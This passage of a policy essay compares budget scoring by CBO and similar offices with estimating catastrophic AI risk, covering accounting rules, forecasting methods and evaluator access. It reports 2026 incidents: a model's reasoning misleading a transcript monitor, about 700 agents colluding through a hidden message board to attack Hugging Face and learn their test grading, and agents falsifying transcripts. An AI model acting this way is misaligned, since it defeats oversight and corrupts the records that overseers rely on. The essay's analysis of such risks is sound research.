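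The next step would be to multiply by the chance that each remaining safeguard fails, as the NRC does with generators. But the incidents give a reason to doubt that AI safeguards fail independently. Anthropic tested whether a monitoring system that reviews transcripts afterward would have caught the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The same faulty reasoning had accompanied the attack and misled the monitor, much as a single flood can disable both of a plant's generators.

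In a larger incident in July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to learn how a test would grade them. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI noticed only on July 19, about a week after most of the agents had stopped.

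The investigators had only six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. AI systems may therefore falsify the records used to assess them, a problem nuclear regulators don't have with generators.

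Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*). This is an informed judgment about severity, but it isn't a conditional probability. An incident may be halfway to a takeover without having an even chance of becoming one. To get a probability, analysts would have to list the remaining barriers between this incident and a takeover, then estimate the chance that each would fail.

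There is no agreed list of this kind. Nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do the same for general-purpose AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind those claims. Several groups could then at least estimate the same incident's conditional probability and compare their answers.

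Precursor counting also requires many small events for every large one. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), Cotra warns that the attack might be the last warning shot people get. If it is, a catastrophe could come before there have been enough near misses to estimate its probability.

### Experiments on parts of a risk model

Experiments can test some parts of a risk model. In an uplift trial, researchers give volunteers a task that resembles one stage of an attack and let a random half use an AI model. Suppose 5 of 100 people finish the task without the AI model, and 15 of 100 finish it with the AI model. The AI model has then tripled the success rate at that stage, at least for people like the volunteers.

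Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such results with a risk model's estimates before feeding them into the model. If a scorer published its prediction before each trial, it could check that prediction within weeks or months. After a few dozen trials, it would also have a small track record of predicting inputs to the risk estimate it wants people to trust.

No trial could measure the whole risk, though. Suppose an unaided group has a 0.1 percent chance of carrying out a billion-dollar cyberattack. The developer thinks the hacking model raises this to 0.12 percent, and the scorer thinks 0.15 percent. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the developer's figure would need more than 400,000 groups of hackers with the model and as many without it. Researchers therefore have to test easier stages of an attack and combine the results.

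Combining results from separate trials requires an assumption that the trials don't test. Suppose an attack has three stages, and an AI model raises the success rate at each from 20 to 40 percent. If success at each stage is independent of success at the others, the chance of completing all three rises from 0.8 to 6.4 percent. If the same people succeed at every stage, it rises from 20 to 40 percent. The AI model adds 5.6 percentage points in the first case and 20 in the second, although the trial results at each stage are identical. Most current risk models assume independence, according to Jackson and colleagues, who think this is rarely justified because an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack tends to be good at others.

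Trial results also go out of date. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise in which the research organization RAND had teams play terrorists planning a biological attack, some with help from a language model. The model made little difference. That was useful evidence about the models of the time, but it is almost no help in judging the far more capable ones of late 2026.

An analyst can do a sensitivity analysis without volunteers, by varying each input over its plausible range and seeing how much the result changes. In the hacking example, the inputs are multiplied together, so each one's effect depends on the ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values. If the number of criminal groups could be anywhere from 40 to 60, the highest estimate is one and a half times the lowest. If the share that gets past the safeguards could be anywhere from one in ten to four in ten, the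 highest estimate is four times the lowest. Because the share is the more uncertain input, the scorer should spend its money on testing the safeguards.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. They acknowledge that a model can pass all these checks without representing the real risk accurately. For example, varying the inputs to the 2002 study of Fannie Mae would not have revealed the route to failure that the study left out.

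### Paying forecasters to agree

When no outcome is available, forecasts can be scored against other forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster predicts the median estimate of a separate group working on the same question, and earns more the closer the prediction is. If forecasters expect the other group to reason carefully, and can't communicate with it, their best strategy is to reason carefully themselves. An employee who exaggerates a risk to win a bigger budget, or plays one down to please a developer, would earn less.

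Peer prediction applies a similar idea to reports of what people have observed. Suppose two testers separately inspect the same AI models for a dangerous flaw that half of the models have. Each tester sees a warning sign in 80 percent of the flawed models and 20 percent of the sound ones. A tester who sees the sign in a model should therefore think there is a 68 percent chance that the other tester sees it too, compared with 32 percent for a tester who doesn't see it.

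The scheme turns each tester's report into one of those two forecasts and uses the Brier score to grade that forecast against the other tester's report. If the other tester is honest, a tester who sees the sign expects a penalty of about 0.22 for reporting it and 0.35 for denying it. Neither tester needs to know whether the model has the flaw.

The weakness is in the proviso. If both testers always report that they saw nothing, each gets a penalty of only 0.10, less than half the penalty for honest testers, so certifying everything would make them look better than testers who do their jobs. More elaborate versions are designed to remove this incentive, but any scheme of this kind rewards agreement, which testers can reach more easily without working out the right answer.

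Forecasters can also agree and be wrong without colluding. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. A forecaster who predicted that the others would say about 2 percent would have scored very well under reciprocal scoring but very badly against the actual result. The tournament asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. We can't tell from the agreement alone whether they were wiser about risk or just better at predicting what others would say.

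The answer also depends on whom the organizers recruit. About 42 percent of the experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously. A scorer would push estimates up by rewarding agreement with the experts, or down by rewarding agreement with the superforecasters.

Adding AI forecasters wouldn't provide much independence. Jackson and colleagues note that the AI forecasters' estimates reflect their training data, and that using AI models to estimate the danger from AI models is somewhat circular.

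Agreement between risk models seems more useful for ranking precautions than for setting a probability. Two models might give estimates of expected damage that differ tenfold, but in both, restricting access might reduce the damage more than extra monitoring does. A regulator could then choose between those precautions without knowing which estimate was right. It would still need to know the expected damage to decide whether either precaution was worth the cost.

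The Forecasting Research Institute treats skill at predicting other forecasters' forecasts as a possible but unproven early sign of long-range accuracy, to be tested as more questions resolve in 2030 and 2050.

### Whether skill on small events carries over to large ones

All of these methods use evidence from events that are common, small or artificial to estimate the risk of something rare and enormous. CBO's defenders make a similar inference when they cite the record of its baseline projections to support its scores for individual bills.

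There is a good argument that skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to catastrophes, because most disasters are sequences of ordinary failures. The two events behind most of the precursor risk at American reactors in the past decade both began with a loss of outside power, one of the most mundane serious problems a nuclear plant can have. Someone who knows how often power fails, how often generators don't start and how often operators cope knows most of what determines the risk of core damage. The habits that made superforecasters good at geopolitics, such as revising their beliefs when the facts changed, don't obviously stop working when the stakes rise. A short-run record also helps filter out bad scorers. If a scorer predicted two serious AI incidents for the next year and forty occurred, it would have trouble defending its estimate of anything worse.

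The best counterargument is that observed failures are a biased sample. Developers find and fix the common ones, so a catastrophe is more likely to come from a failure that their tests don't reveal. Anthropic had tested its models extensively before release and had seen milder forms of the same misbehavior, but it says those tests gave no warning of anything as severe as the 2026 incidents. That increase in severity was modest and happened within one company over a few months. The step from those incidents to a global catastrophe is far larger, and the tournament's results give no sign that people who forecast small things well have special insight into it.

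A short-run record probably deserves more weight when people have already seen more of the events on the path to catastrophe. Criminals constantly attack large companies, so a scorer could test nearly every step of its estimate for a billion-dollar cyberattack within a few years. For an engineered pandemic, it could run trials on some of the early stages, but not on the release of a pathogen. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about how AI systems get past the first barriers to a takeover, but no evidence about how often they would get past the last ones.

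## Shared accounting rules, and what AI risk estimates lack

Two scorers could agree on every fact about an AI model, including how often its safeguards fail and how much it helps criminals, and still publish very different estimates of its risk. One might estimate the risk over a year and the other over a decade, or one might count every attack and the other only those that wouldn't have succeeded without the model. Budget offices deal with this problem through an accounting framework, a set of agreed rules on what to count and how. It has five parts: a unit, a baseline, a time window, a boundary and a way of handling uncertainty.

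### The rules behind a budget score

All five affect the spill bill's score of $190 million. The unit is the dollar, so Congress can add the bill's score to those of a tax cut and a farm program. The baseline is current law, under which towns get back half of their costs. The time window is ten years, so the score excludes costs from year eleven onward.

The score counts only effects on the federal budget. Of the $190 million, $150 million replaces money that towns would have spent on the same cleanups. That $150 million doesn't pay for any extra cleaning, but the score counts it as a cost because the towns' savings aren't part of the federal budget.

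The rule for uncertainty is to publish one central figure, but "central" can mean either the middle of the range or the average of the possible outcomes. For most bills, the two are close together. For terrorism insurance they were far apart, and CBO used the average.

These rules favor some policies over others. In *Broken Budgeting*, the Yale law professor Natasha Sarin argues that the ten-year window works against spending on children. Official scorekeepers put the cost of a universal preschool plan at $109 billion over a decade, but the children who attended wouldn't be working and paying taxes until after that decade. Sarin blames the rules, which Congress sets, rather than the analysts who follow them.

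### Two totals for one tax bill

Much of the 2017 tax law was due to expire at the end of 2025, which would have raised taxes in 2026. A bill to stop that would cost trillions of dollars against a current-law baseline. Senate Republicans wanted to use a current-policy baseline instead, which assumes that expiring tax cuts continue, so extending them costs nothing.

A budget resolution allowed the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee to adjust the baseline used for scoring. CBO (2025) therefore scored the Senate's version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act against a baseline that extended 26 provisions of the 2017 tax law. On June 28 it estimated that the bill would reduce deficits by $508 billion over ten years.

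A day later, CBO answered questions from the committee's senior Democrat about the part of the bill that contained the tax cuts. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) explains that statutes from 1974 and 1985 specify the assumptions for its usual baseline. The tax title would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits measured against that baseline, but would reduce them by $0.3 trillion measured against the chairman's.

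CBO scored the final law both ways too. It would add just under $3.4 trillion to deficits under current law, or reduce them by $366 billion under current policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025). (CBO's $4.2 trillion estimate for the same law also counts its effects on the economy.)

The choice of baseline mattered for Senate procedure as well as publicity. The Senate was using reconciliation, which lets it pass budget bills by a simple majority. As Sarin notes, a reconciliation bill can't increase deficits in the years after the period it covers unless something offsets the increase. CBO found that the tax title would increase those later deficits when measured against its usual baseline, but not against the chairman's.

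Republicans argued that keeping tax rates where they were only preserved the status quo. They had a point, because CBO's usual baseline similarly assumes that many large benefit programs will continue after the laws that authorize them expire.

Democrats rejected the argument, and Roll Call's *Current policy debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025) reports that House Republicans raised similar concerns in softer terms. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower federal debt, warned that a current-policy baseline could let Congress pass costly laws without properly accounting for them. Suppose Congress cuts taxes by $100 billion a year but writes the law to expire after one year, so its scored cost is $100 billion. The next year, Congress extends the cut for nine more years, and a current-policy baseline scores the extension as costing nothing. The government gives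 up $1 trillion in revenue over the ten years, but the two scores add up to only $100 billion.

The chairman's baseline also treated old and new tax cuts differently. It counted the 26 old provisions as continuing past their expiration dates, but the bill's new deduction for tips as ending on schedule after 2028.

### Two ways to cost a loan

The federal government expects to make or guarantee about $1.9 trillion in loans in fiscal year 2026. CBO (2026) uses the same projected cash flows to estimate both that these loans will save the government $12.5 billion over their lifetime and that they will cost it $52.6 billion.

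The two methods differ in how they convert future payments into today's money. Suppose the government lends $100 today and, after allowing for defaults, expects to get $106 back in a year. Under the standard budget method, set by the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, analysts discount the $106 at the interest rate on Treasury securities. If that rate is 4 percent, the repayment is worth about $101.90 today, and the loan saves the government $1.90. The other method, fair value, uses the return a private lender would demand. Private lenders want more than the Treasury rate because borrowers tend to default in recessions, when losses hurt most. If they want 8 percent, the repayment is worth about $98.15, and the loan costs the government $1.85.

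CBO considers fair value the more comprehensive measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* sets out the argument that the budget should reflect this market risk, but notes that the change would raise the recorded cost of federal lending and could make borrowing more expensive. Critics of fair value also object that the government doesn't pay the extra 4 percent to anyone. Years of experience haven't resolved the disagreement. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027*, published later in 2026, projects that next year's loans will cost $51.9 billion under fair value but save $15.3 billion under the other method.

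Budget agencies also have to decide whether to count Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the government took over in 2008 and still controls, as part of the government. CBO does, and it records the fair-value cost of their guarantees. It projected that they would guarantee $1.1 trillion of mortgages in 2026, at a cost of $4.2 billion. Under the standard method, those guarantees would be recorded as saving $13.3 billion. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) treats the companies as private and records only the cash that passes between them and the Treasury.

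CBO uses more than one method even within its own projections. *Accounting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the Federal Budget* explains that CBO switches to OMB's cash method for the current year so that its total matches the one the administration reports.

So the rules of fiscal scoring are less widely shared than the analogy implies, but in each of these disputes an outsider can reconcile the two numbers. The two totals for the 2025 tax law differ by about $3.8 trillion, roughly the cost of extending the 26 provisions. The two estimates for federal loans differ only because of the allowance for market risk. But changing the rules could not have settled the disagreement between CBO and the White House economists over the 2025 tax law, because it depended largely on how fast the economy would grow.

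Known accounting rules therefore help people separate disputes about how to count from disputes about the world. They made it obvious that the Senate majority had chosen the baseline that suited its bill, though they didn't prevent the choice. Fiscal scoring may need only that transparency. If so, a scorer of AI risk wouldn't need universal agreement on the rules, as long as everyone knew which rules produced each number.

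### What counts as an AI catastrophe

American legislators have started to write such rules. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident of a certain size. The EU's Code of Practice uses a broader term, systemic risk, which covers significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

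| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same as SB 53 | No figure |
| A model helps people carry out a cyberattack | Counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Counts if the model's help with a cyber weapon isn't publicly available | Counts |
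| A model manipulates public opinion on a large scale | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |

Because of these differences, the billion-dollar attack in the hacking example could count under the FRONTIER Act but apparently not under SB 53 if criminals direct it themselves and use the model as an assistant. A developer with the same beliefs about its model could therefore report a much lower catastrophic risk under SB 53 than under the FRONTIER Act.

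Some of the FRONTIER Act's details are accounting rules. For example, property damage includes damage to intangible property but excludes falls in share value. If a cyberattack does $300 million of damage to a company and the company's stock then loses $5 billion in value, the attack isn't a catastrophe under the bill.

Both American definitions also lack other parts of the framework. They have no time period, so a 1 percent risk could mean 1 percent this year or 1 percent ever, and no threshold for how probable a risk must be to count as "material."

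Limiting the threshold to a single incident also leaves out harm that accumulates. If a model enables 1,000 cyberattacks in a year and each does $2 million of damage, the total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes close to the threshold. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose using expected harm per year instead, which would count all 1,000 attacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the average damage, then subtract the expected harm without AI, calculated the same way.

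The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one that kills a million. The first model is twice as dangerous when risk is measured as the probability of a catastrophe, but the second is more than 8,000 times as dangerous when it is measured in expected deaths.

Expected harm needs a single unit to cover both deaths and damage, and governments already have conventions for this. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at a little over $13 million when it assesses safety rules, so 50 deaths would count as roughly $700 million, not far from the $1 billion that both definitions use for property. People can object to the conversion, but it is technically feasible.

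### One risk, several correct numbers

Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a certain catastrophe is 0.2 percent a year with a new model on the market and 0.15 percent a year without it. (The numbers are invented.) The absolute risk is the whole 0.2 percent, and the marginal risk is the 0.05 percentage points that the model adds. If the risk stays the same for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus 0.998 to the 10th power, or about 2 percent. These are some of the figures that someone could truthfully report:

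| What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|
| Risk in one year, with the model | 0.2% |
| Risk the model adds in one year | 0.05 percentage points |
| Risk over ten years, with the model | About 2% |
| Risk the model adds over ten years | About 0.5 percentage points |

The largest figure is about 40 times the smallest. A developer would probably prefer to publish the 0.05 and a critic the 2 percent, and a legislator who saw only those two numbers would think the developer and the critic disagreed enormously about how dangerous the model was. If each number came with its baseline and period, simple arithmetic would show that they didn't disagree.

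The ten-year figures also assume that the model stays in use for ten years, but companies usually replace their models much sooner. If this one is withdrawn after six months, it adds only about 0.025 percentage points in total. But if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, and its lifetime has no clear end. Anterola and colleagues adjust the estimate for how the model is released, because people with the weights can also remove the safeguards. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, likewise treat risk as dependent on where and how a system operates, so the same model can have several risk figures.

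To measure marginal risk, a scorer also has to decide what the world without the model looks like. It could be a world with no advanced AI, or today's world with every rival's model still available. Anterola and colleagues found that the leading companies make this choice differently. Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous hacking ability depends on how much more harm is expected than in a world without generative AI. OpenAI's thresholds for hacking depend on what the model can do, with no comparison specified. The same model could therefore cross one of OpenAI's thresholds without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for hacking.

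Comparing each model with its rivals makes it easy to miss a gradual increase in total risk. Suppose the yearly risk was 0.05 percent before AI could help attackers, and ten models then come out one after another, each adding 0.01 percentage points. Every developer can correctly report a tiny marginal risk, even though the total has tripled to 0.15 percent.

The problem is worse when models are close substitutes. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and having either one available raises the yearly risk from 0.05 to 0.2 percent. Withdrawing one model would not change the risk, because criminals would use the other, so each company can say that its marginal risk is zero. A scorer who assessed each model against a baseline that included the other would agree, even though the two models together add 0.15 percentage points.

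Budget analysts face a milder version of this problem when two provisions of a bill affect each other. CBO's estimate for the 2025 tax bill has a separate line for interactions among its titles, so the parts add up to the right total. An AI scorer could similarly estimate the risk from the whole industry first and then divide it among the models. Any rule for dividing it would be somewhat arbitrary, but the shares would add up to the total. In this example, an equal split would give each company 0.075 points.

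The FRONTIER Act would settle a small part of the question. It excludes the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model." A developer couldn't use this exclusion by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion covers only information, though. For a model that actively helps with a cyber weapon, the test is whether the help is publicly available, and the bill doesn't specify whether help from a rival's model counts.

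*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating each risk without language models and then adding their effect, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Without advanced AI, nobody could lose control of it, so the absolute and marginal risks are the same for the industry as a whole.

### When people use AI to do harm

Most of the attacks in these examples involve people, who might have succeeded without a model. Suppose a gang has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in a cyberattack on its own and a 15 percent chance with a model's help. It uses the model, succeeds, and does $1.2 billion of damage. One could attribute a third of the damage, $400 million, to the model, since a third of the gang's chance of success came from it. One could also attribute all of the damage, since the gang used the model, or none, since nobody can show that the attack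 would have failed without it.

The American definitions treat this as a yes-or-no question. If the model materially contributed, the whole $1.2 billion counts and the attack is a catastrophe; otherwise, none of it counts. This rule doesn't fit well with marginal risk, though it is reasonable for a court, which has to decide whether somebody broke the law.

The mismatch would matter once a scorer started to build a track record. Suppose 200 gangs like this one each try an attack with the model's help. About 30 will succeed, of which about 20 would have succeeded without it. A scorer of marginal risk should predict about 10 additional successful attacks, but an official record of attacks to which AI materially contributed might list all 30. The scorer's correct estimate would then appear too low by a factor of three.

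Budget analysts avoid this mistake with the spill bill because they don't compare the program's total spending with the bill's score. People who keep records of AI incidents would have to learn the same distinction.

### The state of common methods

Researchers haven't agreed on how to do the calculation either. Jackson and colleagues report that analysts can represent the steps from a hazard to a disaster with fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or other structures, and that there is no consensus on which suits which risk. If two groups use different structures for the same scenario, their results are hard to compare. Cybersecurity has a shared catalog of the steps in an attack, MITRE ATT&CK, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

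There is no standard way to express uncertainty. A scorer who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percent could publish the median (0.1 percent), the average (0.37 percent) or, to be cautious, 1 percent. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone enforcing a safety threshold may need a cautious upper estimate, while a low estimate may be good enough for deciding which precaution to work on first. They also warn that many current methods produce something like a lower bound, because analysts can model only some of the ways a disaster might happen. A legislator could easily mistake such a figure for the kind of central estimate CBO publishes.

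The experts at their workshop mostly didn't want one official model of AI risk. They expected the field to need several, partly because different questions call for different models, and partly because agreement between models with different assumptions would be reassuring. Several models can still share accounting rules. Climate scientists run many models and can compare the results because the models output the same quantities over the same periods.

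In one attempt at a common format, Wisakanto and colleagues in 2025 adapted the risk assessment methods of nuclear power and similar industries to AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, whose coauthors include Wisakanto, assessors go through a fixed list of a system's aspects, such as its capabilities and what it has access to, and look for hazards in each. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm, and also work backward from possible harms to the features that would allow them. They then place each risk in a band, write down their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

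This would make assessments much easier to compare, since a reader could see whether two assessors had considered the same hazards and where their assumptions differed. Bands are less useful for adding up risk across models, because ten models in a band of 0.1 to 1 percent could together add anywhere from 1 to 10 percentage points of risk.

Anterola and colleagues go further by trying to put numbers into a common format, and their results show the current limits of this approach. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, about a thirtieth as much, because it counts only what victims report to it. The larger estimate includes spending on defense but leaves out stolen intellectual property, so it doesn't match what SB 53 counts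 as damage either. Many of the other inputs are illustrative assumptions. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

### Whether a statute could close the gap

An optimist could say that AI risk estimates lack only conventions, which a legislature can supply. Budget scoring needed legislation too. Before the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the budget recorded loans and guarantees mainly by the cash that moved each year, so a guarantee looked free when the government issued it, even if it was likely to prove expensive. The Act settled that the budget must count a guarantee's cost upfront, though people still argue about the interest rate used to calculate it.

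Congress could do the same for AI. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Department to set the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for developers' reports. Without waiting for a scientific breakthrough, the department could use this power to require developers to report every catastrophic risk estimate as the yearly risk with and without the model, against a specified baseline, with a central estimate and a range.

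Under the bill, however, each organization that wants a license to review developers would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methodologies, subject to minimum requirements set by the department. Two reviewers could both meet those requirements and still produce results that nobody can compare. State laws add to the variety. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a Connecticut pilot program in which reviewers will apply standards set by the state, and an Illinois law that will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. According to the paper, the criteria for judging AI systems aren't yet fully established or consistent between the states and the federal government.

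A skeptic would reply that budget rules work because they apply to an existing record of receipts and spending. CBO and OMB disagree about whether Fannie Mae belongs in the budget, but they can agree on how much cash it sent to the Treasury. The Constitution has required the government to publish a regular account of its receipts and spending since 1789, 185 years before Congress created CBO. A statute can require a scorer of AI risk to subtract the risk without the model from the risk with it, but there is no comparable record of either amount. Creating one would probably be hard, since two measures of cybercrime differ thirtyfold.

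Rules can make estimates comparable even when there is no ledger to check them against, so the skeptic's argument proves less than it seems to. The Treasury's accounts don't show what the government would have spent without a bill, yet CBO routinely subtracts that amount. For terrorism insurance, CBO had no payments to look at, but its estimate was still clear enough for legislators to design a surcharge around it.

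A ledger also limits how far an estimate can drift from reality. When an agency underestimates defaults on student loans, the missing repayments eventually force it to revise the cost. No account will show a shortfall if a scorer underestimates how much an AI model helps criminals. Shared rules wouldn't fix this problem and might hide it, because a figure in an official format looks more reliable than the guesses behind it.

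The optimist seems right that shared rules help people compare estimates, and the skeptic seems right that they don't correct them. In the hacking example, the developer and the scorer used the same unit, period and baseline, but their estimates still differed by a factor of ten. Because they shared those rules, they could tell that they disagreed about the safeguards and how much the model helped each group, which they couldn't have learned from estimates made under different rules.

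How much a statute could achieve also depends on the risk. For cyberattacks, victims, insurers and the police already record some of the losses, and a law could require them to use the same definitions and to note whether the attackers used AI. Within a few years this might produce a rough record of losses. For engineered pandemics and loss of control there are hardly any losses to record, so even if a law made every scorer fill in the same form, most of the entries would still be expert judgment.

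## Scoring governments and scoring firms that hold the evidence

The people who know an AI model best usually work for the company that sells it. Fiscal scorers face the same problem, since the department that runs a spending program knows it best. How much this hampers a scorer depends on who holds the evidence, who can compel its release, and who gains from withholding it.

Regulators can sometimes get evidence that private firms hold. Private companies own most American nuclear reactors and keep the records, but the law makes them report equipment failures, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts its own inspectors at every plant. The strongest comparable power over AI is in the EU, where the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. No American law in force gives a scorer a similar right.

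### What CBO and the OBR can demand

The law that created CBO requires federal agencies to provide any available material that CBO's director considers necessary. Agencies can refuse if disclosure would break another law. CBO can't issue subpoenas, so if an agency stalls, CBO has to negotiate or ask a congressional committee for help.

That exception matters because the best evidence about a benefit program is often its participants' records. The Privacy Act restricts agencies from sharing such records without each person's consent. It allows them to share the records with Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), without that consent, but not with CBO. The Congressional Budget Office Data Access Act, a bill introduced in 2024, proposed to treat CBO the same way as GAO.

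In Britain, a 2011 law lets the OBR see any government information it reasonably needs for its forecasts and demand explanations from officials. In March 2024, the Treasury knew about £10 billion of spending pressures and didn't mention them. Neither power helped, because the OBR had no reason to suspect the pressures existed and so couldn't ask about them.

American officials have withheld evidence more deliberately. In 2003, while Congress was debating the Medicare drug benefit, Medicare's chief actuary, Richard Foster, estimated that the bill would cost well over $100 billion more than CBO expected. The head of the Medicare agency threatened to fire him if he gave his figures to Congress.

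So governments also gain from hiding evidence, but usually not for long. Foster's higher estimate came out less than two months after the president signed the law. Britain held an election in July 2024, and within weeks the new ministers published an account of the spending pressures and blamed them on their predecessors. A government's rivals eventually inherit its files. AI companies have no equivalent handover, although employees can leak files and a court can order their release in a lawsuit.

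### Dutch parties that ask for a score

Since the 1986 election, the Dutch planning bureau (CPB) has costed the platforms of political parties that volunteer. A party submits a detailed list of measures in confidence, CPB's economists ask what each one means, and the party can revise its plans after seeing preliminary results. CPB then publishes the results for all participating parties together.

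CPB can't compel parties to take part, and a party whose numbers don't add up has a reason not to. Geert Wilders's Freedom Party won the most seats in 2023 without submitting its platform. Still, most established parties usually take part, partly because journalists and rivals ask awkward questions of those that don't.

This shows that voluntary scoring can work without any legal power over the party concerned, but the lesson may not carry over to AI, because a Dutch party holds very little of the evidence. Once the party has explained what it intends to do, CPB can estimate the cost from government data and its own models. If an AI developer explained exactly what it intended to release, a scorer would still lack most of the evidence it needed.

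Governments can also lose control of their evidence to private contractors. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditor asked the state's unemployment agency for data about an automated system. The agency depended on an outside developer for such requests and failed to provide credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits.

### What an AI scorer would need to see

In the hacking example, a scorer estimating the number of criminal groups would want the developer's usage data and misuse records, along with police intelligence. To estimate how many groups would get past the safeguards, the scorer would need to test the model, know how the safeguards work, and see how people have defeated them. It could run its own trials of how much the model helps with hacking, but the developer's internal tests would save months.

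Access to the finished model isn't enough to assess some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before its release. The risk can also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which makes good behavior in tests less reassuring. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

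Companies have several reasons to withhold this material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of it would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A description of how testers defeated a model's safeguards, for example, could show criminals how to do the same. Written risk estimates also create legal exposure. If a company writes down a 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion-dollar attack and the attack happens, the victims' lawyers can use the document to argue that the company knew about the danger.

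These are mostly good reasons not to publish the evidence, but weaker reasons to withhold it from a scorer bound to keep it secret. CBO already uses some confidential tax records in its long-term models without releasing anyone's return. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly proposes that auditors verify AI developers' claims through deep but secure access to non-public information, while accepting that many safety details are legitimately confidential.

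The scorer may also need to keep some information from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that results are hard to trust if evaluators lack privacy. For example, a developer that saw a scorer's questions in advance could train its model to pass the test.

Economists argue that a scorer might not need the power to compel disclosure. Suppose criminals can get past the safeguards of three developers' models 10, 20 and 40 percent of the time. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it to the scorer, who assumes the average, 23 percent, for any developer that stays silent. The developers with 10 and 20 percent do better by revealing their figures. Once they have, the scorer knows that the silent developer is the worst. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman separately worked out this logic in 1981.

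The argument fails if developers have innocent reasons for silence. If the developer with the 10 percent figure stays silent to protect a trade secret, the scorer can no longer infer anything from silence. Confidential access would remove most of that excuse. But the scorer also has to know what evidence exists, as the OBR's experience in 2024 shows. A developer that reveals its three best test results and leaves out a fourth doesn't appear to be withholding anything.

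Kalkar and colleagues suggest a milder rule that lets reviewers report that they had insufficient evidence to reach a conclusion. A developer then couldn't win a favorable finding by withholding unfavorable evidence. This seems sensible, though a legislator might not find "insufficient evidence" much more useful than the developer's reassurance.

### The access evaluators got in 2026

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, several AI companies promised to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, sets out what such an arrangement would need to be credible. Within days of the promises, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations had signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton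 and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some other signers run organizations that do this work and so have an interest in getting more access, but that doesn't make the conditions unreasonable.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms fall short of the letter's conditions in several places:

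| Open letter's condition | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|
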